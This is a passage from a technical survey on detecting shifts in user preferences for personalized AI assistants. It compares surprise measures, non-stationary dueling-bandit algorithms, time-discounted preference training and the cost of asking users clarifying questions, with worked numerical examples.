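Surprise depends on what the user did. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 definitions from neuroscience, psychology and machine learning. Three of them cover most of what a preference model needs.

Shannon surprise measures how improbable an answer $a$ was under the current model:

$$S_{\text{Shannon}} = -\ln P_t(a)$$

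Surprise is the same quantity as the loss used to train a reward model, so most systems already compute it. An answer with a predicted probability of 84% has a surprise of 0.17 nats, and one with a probability of 16% has a surprise of 1.83 nats.

Randomness alone can make Shannon surprise high. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Every landing point is very improbable, so every throw has a high Shannon surprise, although nobody learns anything from it. One proposed remedy, residual information surprise, subtracts the surprise of the most probable outcome. When a user chooses between two replies, the result is zero if they pick the more probable reply and the predicted reward gap if they pick the other. Wang and colleagues object that this correction needs the true probabilities, which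 a real system can only estimate.

Bayesian surprise measures how far the answer moved the posterior:

$$S_{\text{Bayes}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid\text{answers including } a)\,\|\,p(z\mid\text{earlier answers})\big)$$

If the posterior is a Gaussian with mean $m_0$ and variance $v_0$ before the answer, and mean $m_1$ and variance $v_1$ after it, this becomes

$$S_{\text{Bayes}} = \tfrac12\left[\ln\frac{v_0}{v_1}+\frac{v_1+(m_1-m_0)^2}{v_0}-1\right]$$

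Suppose a system's estimate of $\lambda$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the system then takes a direct reading of $\lambda$ with noise variance 1. A reading of 0 leaves the mean at 0, while a reading of 2 moves it to 1. Either reading halves the variance.

| Reading | Belief before | Belief after | Fall in variance | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N(0, 1) | N(0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.10 nats |
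| 2 | N(0, 1) | N(1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.60 nats |

A system that monitored only variance would treat these two readings as identical. Bayesian surprise is six times as large for the second, and the whole difference comes from the movement of the mean.

Published values aren't always comparable because authors put the two distributions in different orders. Wang and colleagues use the order above, but Modirshanechi and colleagues put the earlier belief first, which gives 0.15 and 1.15 for the same two readings. A threshold from one paper can't be copied into a system that uses the other definition.

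Bayesian surprise avoids one problem with measuring the distance between two latent states. Stretching or rotating the coordinates leaves it unchanged, because the same transformation applies to both distributions. It still depends on the width of the posterior. If an encoder's variance is four times too small, a given movement of the mean contributes four times too much. The posterior may also move in directions that don't affect any choice the user will face. Postdictive surprise, another of the 18 definitions, avoids this by comparing the model's predictions before and after the answer instead of its beliefs about the state.

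Bayes-factor surprise compares two explanations of the answer:

$$S_{\text{BF}} = \frac{P_0(a)}{P_t(a)}$$

The denominator is the answer's probability under the current posterior. The numerator is its probability under the original prior, as if the user had changed and the system had to start again. A ratio above 1 favours a change. If the system assumes that a change happens with probability $p_c$ before each answer, the probability that one has just happened is

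$$\frac{p_c\,S_{\text{BF}}}{1-p_c+p_c\,S_{\text{BF}}}$$

Suppose the current model gave two clicks a probability of 5% each, so that both have a Shannon surprise of 3.0 nats. In the first, the user prefers a reply with a factual error to an accurate one. Only 5% of new users would do the same, so $P_0$ is also 5%, the ratio is 1, and the click is probably a slip. In the second, the user prefers a short reply to a detailed one. Half of new users would do the same, so the ratio is 10. With $p_c$ at 5%, the probability of a change stays at 5% after the first click and rises to 34% after the second.

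The formula assumes that after a change, everything the system had learned about the user no longer applies. That assumption is too strong for someone who changes jobs but still cares about accuracy, so the ratio works best when the system computes it separately for each aspect of preference.

### One short click from four users

A small invented model shows how the measures differ. It estimates only the chance that a user picks the detailed reply over the short one, and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Each of four users now picks the short reply.

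| User | Earlier answers | Standard deviation before the click | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise | Bayes-factor surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | None | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistent | 20 detailed, 20 short | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.012 | 1.0 |
| Steady | 36 detailed, 4 short | 0.05 | 2.13 | 0.085 | 4.2 |
| Steady, long history | 360 detailed, 40 short | 0.015 | 2.28 | 0.011 | 4.9 |

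Shannon surprise is the same for the new user and the inconsistent one, since the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice for both users. Bayesian surprise is 16 times as large for the new user, because the click greatly changes the model's estimate of that user's preferences but barely changes its estimate for the inconsistent one.

The users in the last two rows have almost the same tastes, but the model has ten times as much evidence about one of them. A contrary click is slightly more improbable for the user with the long history, yet its Bayesian surprise is only an eighth as large, and about the same as for the inconsistent user. So Bayesian surprise barely distinguishes a roughly 50/50 choice from a rare exception to a well-established habit.

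Shannon and Bayes-factor surprise rank the four clicks in the same order, as they always will in this model. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that one is an increasing function of the other whenever the prior makes all answers equally likely. The rankings can differ only if the system has some idea of what new users tend to prefer, as in the example with the factual error.

### When a model is too confident to move

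Wang and colleagues describe a model with a long history as "stubborn". In the Gaussian example, if earlier labels had reduced the variance from 1 to 0.01, a reading of 2 would move the mean only to 0.02, and Bayesian surprise would be 0.02 nats instead of 0.60. The signal is therefore weakest for the users the system has the most data on, even though their changes should be the easiest to notice.

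In *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems*, Hasan and Bunescu (2023) stop the variance from falling below a fixed floor. In the example, a floor of 0.1 would raise the surprise from 0.02 to 0.17. But the floor also prevents the model from ever becoming very sure of anything, including preferences that haven't changed in years.

Their experiment gives the floor only partial support. Hasan and Bunescu tracked readers' preferences over 100 topics from their book ratings, and labelled by hand which of 449 books introduced a topic new to the reader. Ordinary Bayesian regression detected those books with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 54.9%, and the version with the floor scored slightly lower, at 53.4%. The best Bayesian method reached 56.5%, compared with 42.7% for a simple measure of how far a book's topics lay from the reader's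 history. The floor did help in a second task, recommending books that would be both surprising and welcome, where it raised the score from 31.8% to 34.8%. The experiment covered only four readers, and its labels record new topics rather than changes in taste.

Confidence-corrected surprise takes a different approach. It compares the current belief with what a complete novice would conclude from the new answer alone:

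$$S_{\text{CC}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid\text{earlier answers})\,\|\,p_{\text{novice}}(z\mid a)\big)$$

The novice starts with a flat prior, so a long history can't outweigh the answer. For the confident model in the Gaussian example, a reading of 2 has a corrected surprise of 3.8 nats. But a reading of 0, exactly what the model predicted, still has 1.8 nats, because a confident belief always differs from a novice's. So answers would cross a fixed threshold more easily as the model learned. The system has to subtract the corrected surprise of an expected answer, which in this example leaves 2.0 nats at either level of confidence.

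Bayes-factor surprise doesn't fade with confidence either, as the example of the four users shows. Wang and colleagues point out that both measures depend heavily on the choice of prior, which is hard to justify. They also note that all the classical measures are computed from one observation at a time, so they miss patterns that build up over several. They propose tracking how new data change the estimated mutual information between a system's inputs and outputs. They tested this on synthetic problems and a simulated pollution map, but not on preferences. The next section covers changepoint detectors, which add up evidence over several answers.

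Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy correct the uncertainty itself and leave surprise aside. After each rating, PEARL reduces its uncertainty in the usual way. If its prediction error was larger than that user's running average, it then adds uncertainty back, but only in the direction of the misjudged reply's features. The amount added grows with the square of the error and never raises uncertainty above its original level. If a user stopped liking long replies, PEARL would become less sure about length without changing its estimate for accuracy.

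They tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models, and inverted half the users' ratings partway through. Adding uncertainty back raised the ratings of the chosen replies by 2.5 points out of 100 compared with the same system without it. The rule triggered in about 40% of interactions. That does little harm when it only widens the posterior slightly, but a system that asked a question each time would interrupt users far too often.

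### Five hard cases

When a user is inconsistent, Shannon surprise stays high indefinitely even as epistemic uncertainty falls. More comparisons of the same kind would mostly collect more noise, but the inconsistency can have a cause. *DRACULA* (2026), a study of which actions people want a research assistant to take, measured how well users' later choices matched their earlier ones and found scores from 0.434 to 0.945. One user first wanted a report to open with a definition of fall detection because it suited the intended audience. Later, picturing themselves as the reader, they rejected the same opening because they "already know what a fall is". A model without information about the intended reader would receive two contradictory labels. Asking "Who will read this?" would resolve the contradiction, but another comparison would not.

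Someone who switches topic without changing taste can trigger several divergence signals. Suppose our user stops asking about software and starts asking about wine, still wanting detailed answers. Few earlier labels resemble the new comparisons, so posterior variance is high, and the first new labels move the posterior a lot. Measures based on behaviour react even more directly. Bayes-factor surprise should stay near 1, because a model with no information about this user's taste in wine answers predicts much the same as the prior. Asking a question is worthwhile here because it supplies missing information, but the system would be wrong to discard its old labels as out of date.

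When a model is overconfident, its variance and Bayesian surprise stay low even when the user's preferences change. An ensemble doesn't help, because all its members were trained on the same old labels and will make the same outdated prediction. Prediction error and Bayes-factor surprise, however, rise. Asking the user a question would then be very useful, if the update rule gives the answer enough weight to change the model.

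The user with different preferences on the phone and at a desk is harder to help if the model cannot represent the device. The posterior settles on a compromise and narrows around it, while the errors continue. The user then appears to be inconsistent or to change preferences several times a day. Another comparison would only refine the compromise, but an open question might reveal what the model lacks. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's results are consistent with this. PEARL's advantage over a system that always picks the option it currently ranks highest was 3.9 points for users whom the model had predicted well before the inversion, and negligible for users whom it had predicted badly.

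A new user is the easiest case because epistemic uncertainty is high and almost any well-chosen question helps. Bayes-factor surprise is always exactly 1 for the first answer, because the current belief is still the prior and there are no earlier answers to diverge from.

| Case | Epistemic uncertainty | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise | Bayes-factor surprise | Would a question help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
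| Inconsistent user | Low after many labels | Stays moderate or high | Low | Near 1 | Little, unless it uncovers the reason |
| New topic, same taste | High | Moderate | High at first | Near 1 | Yes, but the old labels still hold |
| Changed user, overconfident model | Low | High | Low | High | Yes, if the answer gets enough weight |
| Preferences the model can't represent | Low | Keeps returning | Low | Rises and falls repeatedly | An open question might; a comparison won't |
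| New user | High | Moderate | High | 1 at first | Yes |

No column identifies the cases where a question would help. Asking whenever epistemic uncertainty is high catches new users and new topics but misses users whose preferences have changed. Asking whenever Shannon surprise is high catches those users but also repeatedly questions inconsistent ones. Low uncertainty combined with high Bayes-factor surprise is the best sign of a real change, though a single slip can also produce it.

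### Does latent divergence follow real changes?

The best-known evidence comes from a recommender system at Google, described in *Latent User Intent Modeling for Sequential Recommenders* (Chang, Karatzoglou and colleagues, 2023). The system represented what a user wanted at the moment, such as exploring something new or putting on background music, as a latent state. One network estimated this intent from the user's past behaviour and context, including activity in the previous 15 minutes. A second network used the same information plus the user's behaviour over the following 15 minutes. The divergence between the two estimates is a form of Bayesian surprise, since it measures how much the later behaviour changed the estimate of the user's intent.

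Chang and colleagues then checked whether this divergence was larger when something had visibly changed. They counted a change in search behaviour if the user searched in either the first 15 minutes or the second, but not both. Average divergence was higher for these users than for the rest. It was also higher when people consumed an item they had never consumed before, or one from a topic new to them.

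The result shows that a latent state can register a shift in behaviour, but it falls well short of validating a trigger. Chang and colleagues compare averages and do not report how often a threshold would have caught a change or raised a false alarm. Two groups can have clearly different averages even when most of their members overlap. The measure also needs the next 15 minutes of behaviour, so it can detect a change only afterwards.

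Circularity is also a problem. Chang and colleagues list the number of searches among their examples of the behaviour fed into the networks. If the later search count is an input to the second estimate, an unexpected change in searching should push the two estimates apart almost automatically. The rise for new topics is also ambiguous, because a user who switches topic without changing taste would produce it too.

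A three-week live experiment found that adding the intent model raised users' overall enjoyment by 0.07% and the variety of topics they consumed by 0.10%. Both gains were statistically reliable, and they may be worth having on a platform with billions of users. But the experiment didn't test divergence as a signal. The system used divergence only as a term in the training objective and based its recommendations only on the first network's estimate. Divergence never prompted it to act, and it asked users no questions.

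Later work has measured drift in other ways. *MEMOIR* (2026), a recommender that keeps a memory of past behaviour, divides each user's Amazon reviews into successive periods and combines three quantities. One is how much average ratings vary from period to period, and another is the share of items the user had not reviewed before. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the product categories of adjacent periods:

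$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The score is zero when the two mixes of categories are identical, and unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it doesn't depend on their order. These measures take little computation and need no latent state, but they record what people buy and not why. Someone who reads a different crime novel every week has a high share of new items even though their taste is stable. Amazon reviews don't independently record whose tastes had changed, so the data can't show how often the score is right.

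*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) tests a system on known preference changes, which Chang and colleagues lacked. The system tutors students and chooses at each turn between a direct and an interactive style. In each of 1,000 test dialogues, the student's preference switched to the other style at a random turn between the second and the seventh. The system picked the newly preferred style at the first opportunity in 39.8% of dialogues and never picked it after the switch in 33.8%. Some of the quick successes may have been luck, since a system that had misjudged the original preference would already have been using the right style. The system had trained only on dialogues with fixed preferences, so these figures may understate what a purpose-built detector could do. It still matched the students' preferences better than using either style throughout.

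None of these studies compares a latent divergence with people's own reports that their preferences had changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes data on how 160 people's preferences moved over 13 weeks around planned life events. A researcher could use these data to test whether a model's divergence rises for people whose preferences changed and stays low for the others.

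## Detecting a change that the user has not mentioned

The argument for timing questions by a divergence signal is that changes in users' preferences leave traces the system can see, such as an unexpected choice or an abandoned reply. These traces move the latent state or raise one of the surprise measures, so the system can ask when the signal rises instead of asking at random or on a schedule.

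There is good evidence that preferences change, though much of it is indirect. In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided each person's writing into five consecutive periods, using abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 shoppers, and compared the first period with the last. Depending on the measure, the difference was 1.9 to 7.1 times as large as random variation within the same person's writing. The mix of star ratings, probably the measure closest to a preference, changed by 2.7 times the random amount. Kim and Kim don't assume that every such difference is a change of preference, and a shopper who happened to buy worse products would also give lower ratings.

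The previous section showed that traces of a preference change often move the latent state or raise a surprise measure. The least supported claim is that such changes leave traces at all.

### Changes that leave no trace

Some signs of a change are easy to detect, such as a request that conflicts with a stored preference. *AskStream* (2026), a test of assistants that watch live video, includes such cases. The correct response is to ask about that one preference, without making the user restate the others.

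A system can detect when users tire of something it shows them, but not when they start to want something it has stopped showing. The user with the new job also leaves traces, because they keep closing the assistant's long replies. But suppose the user still likes long replies, and the new job involves comparing suppliers, so replies with tables would now be even better. The assistant stopped using tables a year ago, when the user disliked them. The user reads every reply to the end and makes no surprising choices, so every signal from the previous section stays low.

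*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) describes the same problem in bandit theory. Standard algorithms try an option that looks inferior less and less often, so its number of tries grows only with the logarithm of time. An option with 20 tries in the first 1,000 rounds would get about seven more in the next 9,000. This is too few to notice that the option has improved, so change detectors usually force the system to keep trying every option. Forced tries are unnecessary if all options change at the same moment, because any option on display will reveal the change, or if options can only get worse, because the system then needs to watch only the ones it uses. Neither exception covers a user who starts to like tables, because that option has improved and the others may not have changed.

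*PREFER* (2026) shows the effect in a simulation of a system that summarises product reviews for readers who care about different aspects of a product. The simulated reader's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. A version of the system that chose its evidence partly at random followed the change after a lag. A version that chose without randomness recovered less well, probably because its early choices had locked it into showing the old aspect.

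### Discounting old labels without looking for a change

A system can adapt without detecting a change, by always giving older labels less weight. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, call such methods "passively adaptive" and contrast them with "actively adaptive" methods, which look for changepoints and discard the data from before any they find. Neither term refers to whether the system chooses its own questions.

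The discount factor $\gamma$ of Son and colleagues belongs to a method called non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. It trains a language model directly on dated labels by minimising

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-h_i}}$$

where $t_i$ is the time of label $i$, $T$ is the present, and $h_i$ is the reward of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one, as the language model's own probabilities imply it. With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary DPO.

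Choosing $\gamma$ requires a guess about how much the user will change. Son and colleagues make no assumption about when or how preferences move, but they assume that the designer knows a limit $B_T$ on the total movement. For a model with $d$ parameters, their theory then recommends

$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

In one of their simulations, a vector of eight preference weights stays fixed for 33 steps, rotates by a right angle over the next 33, and then stays fixed again. The total movement is about 3.1, so the formula gives a $\gamma$ of 0.94, at which a label loses half its weight in about 11 steps. The researchers could calculate the total movement because they had designed it, but a deployed assistant doesn't know how much its user's preferences will move. Allowing for change also slows learning. The guaranteed error falls with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving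 it takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for standard methods that assume fixed preferences.

Son and colleagues also tested NS-DPO on the language model Llama 2, using three sets of labels with simulated changes over 100 time steps. In the first, opinions on world affairs moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore dates. In the other two, one automatic scorer replaced another, either suddenly or gradually. NS-DPO's advantage reached up to 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when the switch reversed 70% of the labels or fewer, and when nothing changed. Adding the date to each prompt hardly helped.

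These results show that discounting can work well when the discount is right, but some of the tests made the right discount easy to choose. In the experiments that traded helpfulness against safety, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch. Their formula gives 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A system that knew the date would not need to detect the change. In the small simulation, though, final accuracy was stable for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9, so the exact value may not matter much.

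Keeping old labels at full weight can be worse than adding noise. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) points out that after preferences switch, examples of past success can mislead a model that has learned to imitate success. For our user, those examples would be the detailed replies that earned the most praise in the old job.

Discounting also forgets preferences that haven't changed, unlike the selective approach of Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, and it needs new labels. NS-DPO would give great weight to a recent comparison between a table and a paragraph, but it doesn't prompt anyone to make that comparison. The same is true of *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which avoids retraining by having a model infer the current reward from a few preference examples in its input. Its analysis suggests that choices alone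 may not be enough, and that also recording response times lets the model adapt correctly to preferences it has not seen before.

### Detecting a changepoint and starting again

Kolpaczki and colleagues study dueling bandits, in which a system shows two of $K$ options in each round and observes which one wins. The probabilities stay fixed within a segment and then change abruptly. There are $M$ segments in $T$ rounds, and nobody tells the system when a new one begins. Their algorithm, Monitored Dueling Bandits (MDB), works as follows:

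1. The designer sets aside a share $\rho$ of the rounds for probing. In these rounds the system shows every possible pair in turn, including pairs it believes to be poor. An ordinary dueling algorithm, which assumes fixed preferences, controls the other rounds.
2. For each pair, the system keeps a window of the last $w$ probe results.
3. After each probe, it counts how often one option won in the older half of the window and in the newer half.
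4. If the counts differ by more than a threshold $b$, it declares a change, empties all the windows and restarts the ordinary algorithm from nothing.

Suppose our assistant monitors only the comparison between detailed and short replies, with a window of 20 and a threshold of 6. The user picks the detailed reply 20 times and then starts picking the short one. After three short choices, the older half of the window contains ten detailed choices and the newer half seven. The difference is only 3, so the detector raises no alarm. It raises one at the seventh short choice, when the difference reaches 7. The detector reacts sooner than the pooled estimate, which still favoured detail after ten contrary answers, because it compares old and new answers directly.

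A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Over $T$ rounds without a change, the probability of at least one false alarm is at most $2T e^{-2b^2/w}$. For a single check, the bound is $2e^{-2b^2/w}$, or 5.5% in the example. Raising the threshold to 8 would lower this bound to 0.3%, but the user would have to pick the short reply nine times to trigger an alarm.

Detection uses up labels. Each window must be long enough to distinguish a change from chance, and the required length grows with $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the size of the change in winning probability. Detecting a change half as large therefore takes a window roughly four times as long. Every pair needs its own window, so five reply styles require ten windows. MDB also doesn't pass probe results to the ordinary algorithm, so the algorithm can't learn from those labels. After an alarm, it has to learn everything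 again, including the preferences that had not changed.

More probing costs more rounds but shortens the delay before an alarm. Kolpaczki and colleagues minimise the sum of the two costs with

$$\rho=(K-1)\sqrt{\frac{Mw}{8T}}$$

With five options, ten segments, a million rounds and changes of 0.6, which are typical of the paper's experiments, the formulas give a window of 412 and a probing share of 9%. The system makes about 91,000 probes and, with high probability, detects each change within about 23,000 rounds, or three years for someone who compares 20 pairs of replies a day. These figures are so large partly because the formulas are designed to avoid even one false alarm in a million rounds. A personal assistant could accept more false alarms and use much shorter windows, but it would lose most of the guarantee.

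Regret measures what the system loses by not showing the best option. The version that MDB's guarantee covers, called strong regret, counts the rounds in which at least one of the two displayed options was not the best. Its expected value is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{K}{\delta}\sqrt{MT\log\frac{\delta T}{KM}}\right)+R_{\text{known}}$$

where $R_{\text{known}}$ is the regret of the ordinary algorithm if someone told it the date of every change. The first term is the price of having to find the dates. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee strong regret below the order of $\sqrt{SKT}$, where $S$ is the number of switches. MDB therefore has nearly the best possible dependence on the number of rounds and changes, although its regret grows faster with the number of options.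 Being nearly optimal doesn't make the cost small. In the example, the first term with its constants included comes to about 490,000 of the million rounds.

Kolpaczki and colleagues tested MDB on 500 randomly generated problems for each setting. It accumulated less regret than Saha and Gupta's algorithm, and less than the ordinary algorithm it contained when that algorithm ran without a detector. The ordinary algorithm lost more at each successive change, presumably because it had more outdated evidence to overcome. However, the conditions suited detection, because the changes were large and evenly spaced, the best option changed every time, and MDB's settings were chosen using $M$, $T$ and $\delta$, which had to be known in advance.

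### Probing questions asked without any alarm

MDB sends probes on a fixed schedule and raises an alarm based on their results. Usually a signal comes first and triggers the question, but when a change leaves no trace, the system has no signal until it asks. The practical question is how to keep the probes easy for the user to answer.

A system can probe less often the longer it goes without detecting a change. In *Diminishing Exploration*, Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024) reduce the share of forced exploration over time and raise it again after each detected change, so the designer no longer has to know how many changes to expect. In their simulations, this method generally had lower regret than probing at a constant rate. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) extends it to problems whose options keep changing state even when the system is not using them. However,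 a personal assistant using this method will take longer to detect a change that follows a long quiet period, such as when a user starts a new job after years in the old one.

Another way is to include the current favourite in every probe. Kolpaczki and colleagues' DETECT algorithm first tries to find the best option, then shows it beside each of the others in turn. Weak regret, a more lenient measure, is zero whenever either displayed option is the best, so these probes add none until preferences change, provided that the favourite really was the best. This suits an assistant that shows two replies, since the user can take the good one, but weak regret does not count the effort of reading or skipping the other. Including the favourite also means that the algorithm needs only $K-1$ windows instead of one for every pair, or four instead of ten with five reply styles.

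The third algorithm, Beat the Winner Reset, has no detector. It compares the current champion with each challenger until one has won a required number of comparisons. That number rises as the champion keeps winning and returns to its starting value when a challenger wins. The algorithm therefore keeps testing the champion, and it doesn't require the number of changes or rounds as input. In the simulations, both this algorithm and DETECT had lower weak regret than a version designed for fixed preferences.

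The algorithm in *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) drops options as evidence accumulates against them, but at random times it probes for changes with a replay, a period in which it tests every option again, including the dropped ones. Replays vary in length so that short ones can catch large changes quickly and long ones can catch small changes. When evidence has built up against every option, the algorithm discards its eliminations and starts again.

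An assistant could follow the same principle by occasionally offering a reply with a table beside its usual reply, even when no signal suggests that the user's preferences have changed. A trigger could add questions when the user's behaviour looks unusual, but it cannot safely replace these occasional offers, because they are the only way to discover that an option the user once rejected has become attractive.

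### Which changes are worth detecting

Many changes in preference don't matter to the system's choices. If the user likes plain paragraphs best, the assistant doesn't need to know that the user has started to prefer numbered lists to bullet points. Kleine Buening and Saha give an extreme example with three options. The first always beats each of the others 55% of the time, while the other two reverse their order in every round. A detector that monitored every pair would find a change in every round, even though the best option never changes. They therefore count only switches of the best option, and prove that ANACONDA's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of switches times $T$, without the designer having to know how many switches there will be.

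Even a change of favourite may be too small or too brief to matter. A stricter definition asks when an option has become clearly bad. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, call the regret of option $a$ significant if its losses over some stretch of play, from round $u$ to round $u+n$, add up to enough:

$$g_u(a)+g_{u+1}(a)+\dots+g_{u+n}(a)\;\ge\;\sqrt{Kn}$$

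Here $g_t(a)$, the loss of option $a$ in round $t$, is the probability that the best option of that round beats $a$, minus one half. A significant shift occurs once every option has crossed this threshold at some time since the last shift. Until then, at least one option remains safe to use. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025), which uses a similar threshold for a continuous range of options, explains that the threshold marks where a loss becomes statistically detectable. A smaller loss is about what a good algorithm would incur even with fixed preferences.

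If there are two options and the user now picks the short reply 88% of the time, the detailed reply loses 0.38 per round and crosses the threshold after about 14 rounds. The short reply had already crossed it during the old job, so neither option has been safe throughout and the shift is significant. If the user picks the short reply only 60% of the time, the detailed reply takes about 200 rounds to cross. A change that lasts a month and then reverses may therefore never count as significant.

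Suk and Agarwal proved that even these severe shifts are impossible to track for some users. The user who wants short replies on the phone and long ones at a desk can illustrate the proof. Suppose a coin toss decides which device the user has in each round, the assistant can't see which device it is, and replies come in three lengths.

| Comparison | On the phone | At a desk | What the assistant observes |
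|---|---|---|---|
| Short or medium | Short wins by a hair | Medium wins by a hair | 50% each |
| Medium or long | Medium wins by a hair | Long wins by a hair | 50% each |
| Short or long | Short always wins | Long always wins | 50% each |

The medium reply is safe because it never loses by more than a tiny margin. But every comparison looks 50-50, so the assistant can't discover this. It can't default to medium either, because a different user for whom the short reply is the safe compromise would produce exactly the same observations. Every algorithm therefore has regret of at least $T/8$ on at least one such problem, where regret is now the average gap between the best option and the two shown. This happens even though no significant shift ever occurs. Knowing the device would help, but collecting more labels doesn't.

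Tracking becomes possible if preferences satisfy two conditions in every round. Suppose the user ranks A above B and B above C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C by at least as large a margin as in either of the other two comparisons. The stochastic triangle inequality requires that margin to be no larger than the other two added together. The phone user violates the second condition, because two tiny margins can't add up to the margin of a certain win. When both conditions hold, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm has regret of roughly $\sqrt{K\tilde{L}T}$, where $\tilde L$ is the number of significant shifts, and it doesn't require $\tilde L$ as an input.

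The Bradley–Terry formula satisfies both conditions, so a system could track every significant shift if its users' choices followed the formula, but real choices often don't. Another option is to judge an option by its average success against the others instead of by whether it beats them all. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) uses a notion of significant shift for methods that do this. Its regret bound improves on an earlier one by Saha and Gupta, which required the designer to know how much preferences would change.

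### Training only on interactions that suggest drift

Kim and Kim's SPRInG, from January 2026, adapts a language model to one person's writing. A small set of extra parameters, the adapter, holds what the system has learned about the person, and the rest of the model stays fixed. When a new batch of writing arrives, SPRInG scores each piece of text and trains the adapter only on the 30% with the highest scores. The score is

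$$S = \underbrace{-\log\frac{p_{\text{adapted}}}{p_{\text{base}}}}_{\text{novelty}} + \underbrace{\alpha\log p_{\text{base}}}_{\text{quality}}$$

where each log-probability is an average over the words or word fragments in the text. Novelty is high when the personal model predicts the text worse than the unmodified model does, which suggests that the adapter has not yet learned this side of the person. The quality term favours text that the unmodified model finds probable, so that gibberish doesn't pass for a new preference. SPRInG also keeps up to 50 pieces of text that the adapter still predicts badly and consults relevant ones when it writes.

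Kim and Kim compared several ways of choosing the training data, without letting the model consult stored text. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the generated text shares with what the person wrote.

| Training data in each period | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 0.284 | 0.309 |
| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
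| Highest-scoring 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |

Training on data selected by score did better than training on everything, but so did training on a random 30%. For abstracts, half of the improvement came from training on less data and half from the score. For reviews, selecting by score was only 0.001 better than selecting at random.

It is also doubtful that the score measures drift. Kim and Kim tried different values of $\alpha$, including an infinite one, which removes novelty from the ranking. The results barely changed, at 0.323 for abstracts and 0.313 for reviews. They attribute this to a correlation between novelty and quality, but it means the experiment can't show that novelty caused the gain. The score also tended to be low when Shannon surprise under the personal model was high, with a rank correlation of −0.70 for abstracts and −0.34 for reviews. SPRInG was therefore mostly selecting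 text that the personal model already predicted fairly well.

In another test, Kim and Kim replaced a person's writing with somebody else's for two of five periods, then switched back. ROUGE-1 stayed within 0.007 of its value without the swap, so the abrupt change did not badly disrupt the system. They did not report whether the drift score rose when the other person's writing began. SPRInG also selects 30% of every batch, even if the person hasn't changed. Kim and Kim acknowledge that passing noise or a sudden change of topic can look like drift. To use such a score as a trigger, a designer would have to add a fixed threshold and measure how often it gave false alarms.

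### How many alarms are real

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if changes are rare. Suppose a user's preferences change in 5% of weeks, and a detector raises an alarm in 80% of the weeks with a change and 10% of the weeks without one. Over 1,000 weeks, perhaps from 20 users observed for about a year each, the expected numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
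| Preferences changed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No change | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30%, are real. The detector is still informative, since an alarm raises the probability of a change from 5% to 30% and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1%. But a system that reset itself at every alarm, as MDB does, would discard good labels at about 70% of alarms. Asking the user first is safer, because the answer can show whether the old labels still hold. Whether a 30% chance of a change justifies interrupting the user depends on how burdensome the question is.

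The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 7% if preferences change in only 1% of weeks. At the original rate of change, it rises to 68% if the false-alarm rate drops from 10% to 2%. With the original inputs, waiting for a second alarm the following week would raise the share to 77% if the errors in the two weeks were independent. But it would also miss 36% of changes instead of 20% and delay the response by a week. The errors may not be independent, because an inconsistent user who sets off one false alarm will probably set off another.

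A timetable with the same number of questions works better than one would expect from these figures. Spreading 135 questions evenly over 1,000 weeks means asking about one every seven weeks. If each question covers the right preference and gets a clear answer, the timetable finds every lasting change in less than four weeks on average. The trigger finds 80% of changes in the week they happen, but it may never find the rest if they leave no trace. Its advantage is therefore greatest when a few weeks of outdated replies would do real harm, or when preferences change and change back before the next scheduled question. Asking some questions on a timetable and the others when the trigger fires would limit how long a change that leaves no trace could go undetected.

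## When a question is worth its cost

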